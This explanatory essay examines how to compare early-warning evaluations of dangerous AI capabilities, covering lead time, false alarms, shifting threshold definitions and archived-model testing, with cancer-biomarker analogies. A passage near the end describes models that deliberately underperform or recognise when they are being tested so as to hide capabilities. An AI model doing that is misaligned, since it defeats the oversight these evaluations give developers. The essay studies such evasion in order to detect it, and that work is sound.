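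difference in published lead times = lead-time gain + (*E*_new − *E*_standard),

where the two *E*s are the dates of the events used for each test. Here, the lead-time gain is −1 month and the events are 6 months apart, which gives the misleading difference of 5 months. The last term disappears only when both tests use the same event.

The correction can go in either direction, because the declaration can come before or after the attack. It came first in the invented example, but in the real cyber record, OpenAI declared Astra Critical 52 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. If two tests raised alarms on the same day, one with its lead time counted to that declaration would appear to give 52 days more warning than one counted to the start of the attack. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the date of each alarm as well as the lead time, so that readers can recalculate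 the lead times using the same event.

### When a developer redefines the event

Even within one company, the event that a threshold refers to may soon change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because Google judged that it had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios and at some stages of an attack. Google was still investigating whether the model had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

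At the time, a model reached the critical level if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific procedures, substantially increasing the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. In September, Google widened the definition to cover attackers with low to medium resources. A model now reaches the level if it gives them enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

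In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under the revised framework, even though it made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. These included a notable improvement over the older Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. Performance did not change significantly on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Experts found the model's answers generally accurate but lacking the detail and new information that an attacker would need. The main benefit was saving time.

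Google describes the revised framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may be right. An alarm triggered by textbook knowledge could come long before a model gives an attacker much practical help. But the two results don't show whether the alarm stopped because the model changed or because the definition did. Assessors would have to judge both models under both definitions to find out. The revision did not remove every alarm, since the cyber alarm continued under it.

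Such a change in definition could decide whether a new evaluation's warning counts as early. Suppose the evaluation raised an alarm about Gemini models on 1 September 2025, and researchers chose "Google's alert threshold is reached" as the target event. The alarm was a month late under the old definition, but under the new one the event had still not happened in November, so the alarm was either false or at least two months early.

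A company can also reverse its judgement about whether a model reached a threshold, even when the definition stays the same. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. An evaluation that warned of this event would have looked right in August and wrong by November. Google DeepMind expects that its approach may keep changing as research develops, so a comparison should record the threshold's wording as well as its name, and whether the company later reversed its judgement.

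### When the standard test defines the event

The hardest problem arises when researchers use the standard test to decide whether the event has happened. This happens with acute kidney injury, which doctors usually diagnose from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Creatinine can take a day or more to rise after the damage begins. It can also rise when the kidneys are getting too little blood but are not yet damaged. Researchers have looked for markers that respond sooner, such as NGAL, a protein that injured kidney cells release. If they judge such a marker by whether creatinine later rises, they will count the marker as wrong in cases where it is right and the creatinine test is wrong.

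A good marker can do badly when it is judged against creatinine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have kidney damage, and a new marker identifies exactly those 200. Creatinine rises in 160 of them and also in 80 patients without damage.

| | Actual kidney damage | Diagnosis by creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of "events" | 200 | 240 |
| Events the new marker catches | 200 (100%) | 160 (67%) |
| New marker's alarms without an event | 0 | 40 |

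The marker is perfect, but when it is judged against creatinine, it appears to miss a third of the events, and one in five of its alarms appears to be false. Creatinine would get a perfect score on the same comparison because it defines the events.

Circularity can also favour a new test. Under an older definition of sepsis, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if at least two of four signs are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. A 2016 definition instead requires signs that organs are failing. A prediction system that uses temperature and heart rate has an advantage under the older definition, because those signs are part of the definition. It might raise an alarm when one sign becomes abnormal and be credited with predicting sepsis when a second does.

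OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity carries a similar risk. OpenAI looks for three skills: finding and exploiting advanced software flaws, automating whole attacks, and operating consistently. It tests these with professional-level hacking challenges, a simulated network, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High, but it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the results meant it could no longer rule that level out.

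If the target event is "OpenAI treats a model as High" and the current standard is these three benchmarks, the standard's alarm and the event come from the same results. The standard therefore has a lead time of about zero and almost no chance of a false alarm or a miss. A new test that turned positive for an earlier model might have found the danger sooner, or it might contain similar tasks with a slightly lower passing score. The date of OpenAI's decision doesn't show which explanation is right.

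That date may also have depended partly on chance. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the professional hacking challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on operational consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. If the CVE-Bench gap was decisive, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could have moved the event from one model to another.

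Researchers can reduce the circularity by using evidence from outside both tests to decide whether the event has happened. Google partly did this for Gemini 3 Pro by using different sets of challenges to judge the cyber alert threshold and the critical level. A model could therefore cross the alert threshold without automatically counting as having reached the critical level. But Google developed both sets with the same outside partner, so they may share some blind spots.

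OpenAI also went beyond benchmarks before it declared Astra Critical. In expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are closer to the capability in OpenAI's definition than a score on a fixed set of challenges. The definition still leaves room for judgement, because one route to the Critical level requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI does not specify how many.

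## How do false alarms and misses affect the comparison?

One evaluation may give a longer lead time than another before the same event only because its alert threshold is lower. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, which are alarms that aren't followed by the target event. Two lead times are therefore comparable only when both evaluations have the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose researchers run two tests on ten lines of models in which the event occurs and ten in which it does not. Test A raises its alarm an average of six months before the event, but it also raises false alarms in 4 of the 10 lines where the event does not occur. Test B gives three months' warning and has only 1 false alarm in 10. But B gives the earlier warning when the two tests have the same false-alarm rate, because raising A's threshold until it also has 1 false alarm in 10 cuts its lead time to two months.

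### Lead time against false alarms

Matching the tests at one false-alarm rate may not settle which is better. Suppose the researchers try several thresholds for each test.

| False alarms in 10 negative cases | Test A's lead time | Test B's lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 5 months |

A developer that can tolerate only one false alarm in ten should choose B, and one that can tolerate four should choose A. *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999) introduced a curve for this kind of comparison, the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC). Each point on the curve shows the false-alarm rate and the timing of the alarm at one threshold. The better-known ROC curve plots the share of events a test catches against its false alarms. Unlike an AMOC curve, it ignores time, as the documentation for the software library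 Temporian notes. Researchers should report the share of events caught alongside an AMOC curve, as they should with average lead times.

Provost (2001), in slides for a talk on the same method, recommends counting false alarms per unit of time. This matters for AI evaluations because a developer who tests more often gets more warning but also more false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a developer runs it, four independent runs a year give a 19% chance of at least one, and twelve runs give 46%.

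Researchers can compare tests at different false-alarm rates if they can decide how much warning they would give up to avoid one false alarm. At their original thresholds, test A gives a total of 60 months of warning across the ten positive cases and test B gives 30, but A also has three more false alarms. If every month of warning is equally valuable, A is better as long as researchers would give up less than ten months of warning to avoid a false alarm. That assumes equal numbers of positive and negative cases. With 100 negative cases for every ten positive ones, A would have 30 more false alarms than B, and it would be better only if researchers would give up less than one month of warning to avoid each one.

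Ten negative cases are too few to measure the false alarm rate well. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Researchers can create more negative cases by designing small training runs in which the capability cannot form, but they can't do this for a company's largest models.

### A deadline for the event

False alarms are hard to define when capabilities keep rising. If some model will eventually reach the critical threshold, no alarm raised before then can be called false. Even a test that raised an alarm for every new model would have no false alarms and no misses.

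Researchers avoid this by fixing a warning window and counting an alarm as correct only if the event occurs within that time. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar limit in one of its tasks, which is to predict whether a driver will switch on driving assistance within the next one, three or five seconds. Without a time limit, "yes" would be a safe answer for most drivers who use the system at all.

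They also tested how well models could predict that a driver would take back control. The models could recognise a takeover that had already begun, largely from the driver's own inputs. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended each recording before the takeover, every model scored close to the base rate, the score expected from guessing. An AI evaluation also needs to be compared with the base rate. If the target event occurs within 60% of all 12-month periods, an alarm on a random date will be correct 60% of the time, so a new test whose alarms are correct 65% of the time offers only weak evidence that it can predict the event.

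The choice of window can also reverse the ranking of two tests. Suppose each test raises one alarm in each of ten model lines, and the event eventually occurs in all ten. The delays between alarm and event, in months, are:

- new test: 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20
- standard test: 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 14, 16, 22 and 30

| Warning window | New test's false alarms | Standard test's false alarms |
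|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 12 months | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 24 months | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No limit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With a six-month window, the new test has twice as many false alarms as the standard, and with a 12-month window it has half as many. Anyone who chooses the window after seeing these delays can therefore determine which test has fewer false alarms.

A window shorter than the time needed to put safeguards in place would count only alarms that came too late to use. The longest useful window depends on how long a developer would be willing to keep safeguards in place before the danger arrives. If that is a year, an alarm 20 months early is a false alarm for that developer, even though the event eventually occurred.

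Researchers also can't call an alarm false until its window closes. With a 12-month window, a three-month-old alarm could still prove correct. If researchers count recent alarms that have already proved correct but leave out those that are still undecided, they will overstate the share of correct alarms.

### Crossing the threshold by luck

Some false alarms happen by chance. Suppose a test has 12 challenges and raises an alarm when a model solves at least six. A model with a 35% chance of solving each challenge is well below that 50% threshold, but it will still trigger the alarm 21% of the time. With 48 challenges and a threshold of 24, the false alarm rate drops to about 2%.

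Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false crossing, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A new suite of ten tests that counts any crossing as an alarm will therefore often give earlier warning than a single standard test, even if none of the ten detects danger any better.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a result that could be due to chance. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. If the agent were no better than o3 and the questions were equally hard, it would still answer four or more correctly about 5% of the time. SecureBio used seven sets of questions and tasks, so the chance of getting at least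 one such result by luck would be about 30%. An automatic alarm would have relied on the score alone, but SecureBio also had two virologists test the agent by hand, so its judgement didn't depend on the score.

The same system card also includes results for ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for o3 with web browsing, about one question above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed more cases in which the model might have found the answers online, o3's score fell below the expert's. If the alert threshold had been the median expert's score, o3's original score would have set off an alarm, but its revised score would not.

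Confidence intervals help account for noise, but researchers have to decide which end of the interval to use. In the 12-challenge test, the alert threshold is a 50% success rate, or six successes. A developer that wants to be sure a model has crossed it could wait until the whole 95% interval is above 50%, which takes 10 successes. A more cautious developer could raise the alarm as soon as the interval includes 50%, which takes three. Because the rule affects when the alarm is raised, both tests in a comparison need to follow the same one. OpenAI warns that its own intervals can be too narrow for small test sets, because they reflect variation between attempts at the same problems but not the choice of problems.

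Another remedy is to require two consecutive crossings. If each run has a 5% chance of a false crossing and the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%. For a developer that tests monthly, the chance of a false alarm over a year drops from 46% to less than 3%. The second test delays the warning by one testing interval, which is three months for a developer that tests quarterly. The developer can avoid most of that delay by retesting immediately with new tasks. Reusing the old tasks would not help if the model had found the answers online.

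### OpenAI's biology alarm

It can be hard to say whether an alarm was false, as the best-documented alarm about biological weapons shows. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High designation. The question was whether the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI already considered its earlier models "on the cusp" of High, and reasoned that a series of small improvements could add up to crossing that threshold. It soon made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model.

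A trial of a closely related question was already under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the language-model group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

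The simplest interpretation is that OpenAI's alarm was false. The result was also much lower than people had predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% with language models and 12% without. One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote for METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

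But so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the effect could plausibly be anything from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling. The trial also did not test exactly what OpenAI had classified. Hong and colleagues list o3 and, from 7 August, GPT-5 as available models, but not ChatGPT agent.

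Alternatively, the alarm may have been correct but early. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. The original analysis recorded that 56 participants with access to language models had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded may have been as high as 41%.

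The language models had often given bad advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. If bad advice was the main obstacle, newer models may help novices much more. This would still need to be tested in a laboratory, because better advice at one step does not show that more people would finish. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

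The outcome may also have been too narrow to reveal help that the models did give. The participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others. The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But those tasks resemble the question-and-answer tests that helped raise concern, so the result adds little to the case that novices could cause harm in practice.

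A trial with novices may also leave out the people the model helps most. The experts OpenAI consulted expected graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience to benefit most from ChatGPT agent. Outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. These are good reasons to study experts, but they don't show that the alarm was correct by its own definition, because OpenAI's High level concerned novices.

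The evidence counts against mid-2025 models having already given novices a large practical advantage. It doesn't show whether they gave a smaller one, or whether a 1.4-fold improvement would be "meaningful" help. Whether the alarm counts as false therefore depends on the event it is judged against and the time allowed. If the event is a published trial, within 12 months, in which language models significantly increase the number of novices who finish the whole sequence, the alarm was false by 17 July 2026. This is partly because nobody published a trial of newer models that might have made it correct. The METR article proposes running such trials every six months, and describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial cost $1.9 million.

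OpenAI's decision could have been sensible even if the alarm was false. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. A company that fears a miss far more than a false alarm should set a low threshold and expect fairly frequent false alarms. A new evaluation that raised the alarm later but had a much lower false-alarm rate might be a better test but no more useful for that decision.

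### Warnings that prevent the event

After its alarm, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to flag them for review. If nobody then uses the model in a biological attack, the model may have been incapable of helping, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Counting every alarm that isn't followed by an attack as false would penalise a test whose alarm led to effective safeguards.

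Developers usually act on the standard test's alarms but not on a new test's, which can badly distort a comparison. Suppose an attack would occur in each of ten model lines if nobody intervened. The standard test catches eight in time, and the developers' safeguards prevent all eight attacks. Researchers run a new test alongside it without telling the developers the results. The new test catches only five, but these include the two that the standard test missed.

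| | Standard test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in time, out of ten attacks that would have occurred | 8 | 5 |
| Alarms in time, out of two attacks that did occur | 0 | 2 |
| Apparent false alarms | 8 | 3 |

The recorded attacks make the better test look useless and the worse one look perfect. Leaving out the lines where developers intervened doesn't correct this, because it removes every case the standard test caught.

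Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing an event that safeguards cannot prevent, such as the first time an unprotected version of the model shows the capability. Hong and colleagues' trial came close to this because its language models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). But a developer might also respond to an alarm by stopping a training run or removing dangerous material from the training data, and the capability itself might then never appear.

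Keeping a new test's alarms secret would prevent responses to them from distorting its record, but only if nobody acted on the standard test either. Such inaction would be hard to justify for a severe threat. The METR article argues instead that companies should have safeguards tested and ready before a trial shows they need them. This is sound advice for preventing harm, but it will make real attacks a less reliable measure of which warnings were correct.

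### Capabilities that tests miss

Weak elicitation causes misses as well as late alarms, and it can have an ordinary cause. ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was running two of its biology tests on it. The agent began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, instead of carrying out long chains of searches and calculations as it had before. It then scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio had selected. Anyone relying on those scores alone could have concluded that the newer system was less capable.

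Trials with people can miss capabilities too. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often did better than novices using them. A determined attacker might learn to get more out of a model than a volunteer with four hours of training, and other people might build tools that make the model easier to use.

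Unlike a lower threshold, better elicitation can increase lead time without raising the false-alarm rate, because it can reveal more of what models can do without raising the scores of models that lack the capability. But if testers use methods that no attacker could afford, some of their alarms will come long before any attack and may fall outside the warning window.

A model that deliberately underperforms is a harder problem because its low scores are not random. More challenges and repeated runs reduce noise, but here they would only measure a misleading score more precisely. Requiring two consecutive crossings would make a miss more likely, since the model would have to fail to hide its capability twice in a row.

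Using several tests may not reduce misses much. If two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models independently, both will miss only 4%. But if the misses happen because some models recognise when they are being tested, both tests may miss the same 20%. Those models are likely to include the most capable ones, so a test's record on weaker models could overstate how well it will work on stronger ones. The test's false-alarm rate wouldn't reveal this problem, because models that hide a capability trigger fewer alarms.

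To estimate this kind of miss, researchers can take a model known to have a harmless version of the capability, instruct or train it to hide that capability, and see which of the two tests still raises an alarm. This may underestimate the misses, since a model that learned to hide a capability on its own could do so in ways the researchers did not think to try.

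## Can measurements taken before the event be used?

Researchers can't calculate a lead time until the target event has happened, so comparing two evaluations on new models can take years. It is quicker to use serial measurements, which are repeated measurements of one line of models, or one training run, at points before the event. Researchers run both evaluations on each model and see which turns positive first. They can do this after the event if someone has kept the models from those points.

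Medical researchers have long used measurements taken before the event, by testing frozen blood from people who later became ill. Several tests that worked well on diagnosed patients gave little warning on earlier blood samples. Two recent experiments on small AI models also found that a signal can track an event very accurately without giving much notice of it.

### Checkpoints, releases and repeated tests

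Checkpoints give the most detailed series. Because the architecture and training method usually stay the same throughout a run, researchers can see whether a precursor appears before the capability. They measure the lead time in training steps, and it can't be longer than the run. Checkpoints also don't cover abilities that the finished model gains later from better tools or further training.

Checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. Nghiem and colleagues, who tried to predict when finetuning would make a model misaligned, tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from only 36 runs. Of those runs, 24 became dangerous and so had an event to predict, which makes the sample size 24 for questions about timing.

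Successive releases of a model line give lead times in calendar time, which is what a developer needs, but there are usually only a few releases, and they come at uneven intervals. If the new test turns positive on the third release and the standard test on the fourth, the gain is the time between those two releases, so it depends on the developer's release schedule as well as on the tests. A developer may also change the architecture, data and finetuning at once, so a precursor that appears one release before the capability may have no causal connection with it. The version that matters most may also be missing from the series if the company held it back because it did badly on safety tests.

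Testers can also re-evaluate the same model as their methods improve, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. The model's weights stay the same, so a rising score reflects better testing and can't show that a capability was approaching. It can show that an earlier negative result was wrong, and therefore how late the first positive result came. If anyone can download the model's weights, rising scores can still warn of misuse in advance, because attackers' tools improve too.

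| Series | What it can show about lead time | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | Whether the alarm comes before the event, and by how many steps | How much notice a developer gets between models, or of abilities added after training |
| Successive releases of a model line | Lead time in months, to the nearest release | What happened between releases, or in versions the developer held back |
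| Repeated tests of one model | How late an earlier test detected a capability | Whether the next model will gain a new capability |

### Running a new test on old models

Retrospective comparisons of AI evaluations mostly have to use released model versions. Researchers collect the versions that came out before the event, run the new test and the standard test on each, and date each test's alarm to the first version that crosses the alert threshold. This takes weeks instead of years and compares both tests on the same models. But the researchers already know which version turned out to be dangerous, and that knowledge can affect the comparison.

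Old models are often hard to obtain. Once a developer withdraws a model from public access, outsiders can test it only if they can download its weights, so they may be unable to test the first model that had the capability. Leaving out model lines with missing versions can also bias the result, because developers that release models quickly may also retire them quickly, and their lines may have the shortest time between alarm and event.

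A more serious hazard is choosing the test's tasks after seeing which models succeeded at them. Suppose researchers have five model lines and 200 candidate tasks, all unrelated to the dangerous capability. If each task has an even chance of turning positive before the standard test in any one line, about one task in 32, or six of the 200, will do so in all five lines by luck. A test made of those six would look excellent on the archive but would probably do no better than chance on the next model line.

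Testing old models with newer elicitation tools can also distort the measured lead time. Suppose a developer released models on 1 March, 1 September and 1 December, and testers first demonstrated the dangerous capability in the December model. A year later, researchers run a new test with much better tools, and the March model crosses its alert threshold. The lead time seems to be nine months. But with the same tools, testers might have been able to demonstrate the capability in the September model, which would cut the lead time to six months. The standard test might also have flagged the March model with those tools, in which case the new test gave no earlier warning. Researchers can use either the tools available at the time or today's tools for the whole comparison, but they can't mix the two.

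Leaked answers can make either test give its warning earlier. A model that finished training before a test existed can't have learned its answers, but later models may have. If the standard test has been public for years, leaks could make the new test look late by comparison. An old model with web access today may also find solutions that nobody had published when it came out, and so pass a test it would have failed at the time.

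The test itself may also change. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which revised its time-horizon measurements and re-estimated older models. The estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If a developer had set its alert threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the original measurement and above it on the January one. A full 20% cut would have put it below again, at 2 hours 51 minutes.

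METR was right to re-estimate the older models, since otherwise a change in the test could look like progress in the models. But each revision can change the dates of past alarms. If the horizon doubles every four months, lowering the estimates by 20% delays an alarm by about 39 days. A researcher who takes one test's alarm date from a revised series and the other test's from an older publication could mistake that delay for a difference between the tests.

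Most of these hazards make the new test look better than it is. Its designers know which models became dangerous, and they have better tools than anyone had at the time. If the test still doesn't give earlier warning than the standard on archived models, it probably won't on future ones. Success on archived models is weaker evidence, because hindsight could account for some or all of it.

### Blood samples from before the diagnosis

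*Pivotal Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Biomarker Used for Classification or Prediction* (Pepe, Feng and colleagues, 2008) describes a medical study design that removes much of this hindsight, called PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation). Researchers collect samples from a large group of people before anyone knows who will become ill. Later, they choose patients and healthy controls at random from that group. The laboratory then measures the new marker without knowing which samples came from patients. Because collection comes first, the outcome can't influence which samples exist or how staff handle them.

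Pancreatic cancer research shows how much the timing of the samples matters. *Prediagnostic Serum Biomarkers as Early Detection Tools for Pancreatic Cancer* (Nolen, Brand and colleagues, 2014) tested a panel of three blood proteins chosen using 343 diagnosed patients and 227 healthy people. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the panel detected 82.4% of those patients. The researchers then applied it to samples from a cancer screening trial, taken up to 35 months before diagnosis, and submitted their predictions before learning who had developed cancer. The panel detected only 30.4% of the future patients, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. It performed no better than the established marker, CA 19-9, did alone.

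One likely reason is that an advanced tumour changes the blood more than a small one does. Age may also have accounted for some of the difference in the original comparison, because the patients had a median age of 68 and the healthy people a median age of 56. In the trial, the controls were close in age to the future patients. AI researchers could easily make a similarly uneven comparison. If a new evaluation separates a 2026 model that has a dangerous capability from 2023 models that lack it, that proves very little, because almost any difficult test would separate them too.

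Nolen and colleagues then looked for a better panel, and their results show how choosing one after seeing the diagnoses can exaggerate its benefit. In the first half of the trial samples, whose diagnoses they now knew, adding a second marker to CA 19-9 raised the share of future patients detected from 17.9% to 30.4%. In the second half, which they had not yet seen, the share rose from 25.3% to 31.7%. That gain was about half as large, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

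The pancreatic cancer researchers could hold back half of their samples because the trial enrolled 152,810 people, 135 of whom had a confirmed pancreatic cancer that the team could study. There are far fewer lines of frontier models, so AI researchers who set half of them aside might have only two or three left for choosing the test.

*A Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Analysis of Pre-Diagnostic Blood Plasma Biomarkers* (Mason, Lundberg and colleagues, 2022) used samples from 154 people who later developed pancreatic cancer, some taken 18 years before diagnosis. On a scale where chance scores 0.5, CA 19-9 scored above 0.99 at diagnosis and 0.92 in the six months before it. In single samples taken earlier than that, neither CA 19-9 nor a model combining four markers could identify future patients. The paper also cites a panel of 15 small RNA molecules that did better than CA 19-9 at diagnosis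 but scored only 0.60 to 0.65 on earlier samples.

Using repeated samples from the same people, Mason and colleagues found that CA 19-9 began to rise about two years before diagnosis on average. But few patients followed the average. Of the 21 patients sampled both before and at diagnosis, only one had a raised level beforehand, and that was less than six months before diagnosis. A few patients with early rises had apparently pulled up the average. An average trend across several model lines could likewise mislead a developer by suggesting a long warning period that most lines don't have.

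### Better detection without earlier detection

Ovarian cancer researchers have compared new tests with a current standard, the blood marker CA125. In *Bayesian and deep-learning models applied to the early detection of ovarian cancer*, Abrego, Zaikin and colleagues (2024) used stored samples from a British screening trial, covering 44 women who were later diagnosed and 180 who were not. They set each test's threshold at 90% specificity, a false-alarm rate of 10%. They measured lead time from a woman's first positive sample to her diagnosis. They analysed the samples with a statistical model and a neural network, both of which used a woman's earlier readings as well as her latest one.

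| | CA125 alone | CA125 plus a second marker, HE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, statistical model | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Mean lead time, statistical model | 1.92 years | 1.91 years |
| Cancers caught, neural network | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| Mean lead time, neural network | 1.88 years | 1.77 years |

The combined test caught more cancers than CA125 but did not catch them earlier on average. Each test's average includes only the cancers it caught, so the averages may hide a small improvement. The combined test caught every cancer that CA125 caught, plus a few more. If those extra cancers were caught with little lead time, they would have lowered the combined test's average even if it caught the others slightly earlier. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing lead times only for cancers that both tests caught, and AI researchers can do the same for model lines that both evaluations flagged.

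An earlier study of samples from the same trial had more promising results. *Improved early detection of ovarian cancer using longitudinal multimarker models* (Whitwell, Worthington and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for the more aggressive cancers, two combinations of markers turned positive before CA125 alone did, one by 15 months and the other by 18. The 15-month combination used the same two markers, CA125 and HE4.

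Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Whitwell and colleagues drew a smooth curve through all the women's scores and read off when it crossed the threshold, whereas Abrego and colleagues found the first positive sample for each woman. The earlier study also used several years of readings for its new tests but only the latest reading for the CA125 test, so some of the gain may have come from using trends, which a laboratory could do with CA125 alone. The study tested the combinations on only 22 aggressive cancers, and the paper acknowledges that the combinations may fit those women too closely. In samples taken one to two years before diagnosis, the best combination caught 37.5% of all the cancers and CA125 caught 9.4%, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

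Lead times can differ by months depending on whether they are calculated from individual samples or from lines fitted to them. In *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125*, a study of bowel cancer, Thomas, Fourkala and colleagues (2015) calculated lead times for the marker CEA both ways. At the lower of two thresholds, the first positive sample came an average of 24.1 months before diagnosis. The fitted lines crossed the threshold 36.2 months before diagnosis for early-stage cancers and 28.6 months before for late-stage ones. With the higher threshold, the average for first positive samples fell to 16.9 months, but the false-alarm rate in the last year before diagnosis also improved, from 19% to 5%.

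Seven of the 100 women in the study had high CEA levels that stayed flat throughout. Three of them developed bowel cancer, one had a benign growth and three had neither. At the lower threshold, the three with cancer would count as detected in their first sample, with the longest lead times the study could record, even though their CEA levels had not changed. Smoking raises CEA and may explain some of these levels. Only three of the seven women answered a question about smoking, and all three had smoked. An AI evaluation could get the same undeserved credit if the oldest model in an archive already passes it. It would appear to give the earliest warning the archive allows, with no evidence that it was responding to anything. To show that an alarm anticipates an event, a series needs at least one negative result before the first positive one.

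The standard test can also influence which samples exist. In the ovarian cancer trial, a worrying CA125 result led to extra blood tests, so the women it flagged had more samples in storage. Whitwell and colleagues avoided this bias by using only the scheduled annual samples. Archives of AI models may be uneven for the same reason. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more than usual because earlier models had crossed its alert threshold, and a developer might likewise save more checkpoints after its standard test raised an alarm. A new test would then have fewer chances to turn positive before the alarm, which it must do to beat the standard.

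Elicitation makes testing an archived model different from testing a blood sample. A laboratory's methods affect how accurately it measures a protein, but not how much of the protein was in the sample. Giving an old model better tools changes what it can do, so two teams could test the same archived model competently and reach opposite results.

### A monitor with high accuracy and no lead

Researchers who train the models themselves have every checkpoint and don't need an archive. Nghiem and colleagues finetuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on various sets of good and bad examples. Their monitor uses seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they instructed the original model sometimes to show the trait and sometimes to do the opposite, and recorded the difference in its internal activity as a direction. During finetuning, they measured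 how far the model's activity had shifted along each direction as it read 115 neutral prompts. They fitted a statistical model on four sets of finetuning data to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, then tested it on three other sets.

The monitor had an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.989, which means it gives a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 98.9% of the time. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. But its median lead time in the 24 runs that became dangerous was zero, and its alarms ranged from 20 steps before the event to 10 steps after it.

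These results are compatible because AUROC and lead time depend on different checkpoints. Most of the pairs of checkpoints used to compute AUROC are easy to tell apart, such as one from the end of a harmful run and one from a harmless run. Lead time depends only on the few checkpoints around when a run becomes dangerous. A monitor that raised its alarm exactly when each run became dangerous would classify every checkpoint correctly but give no warning.

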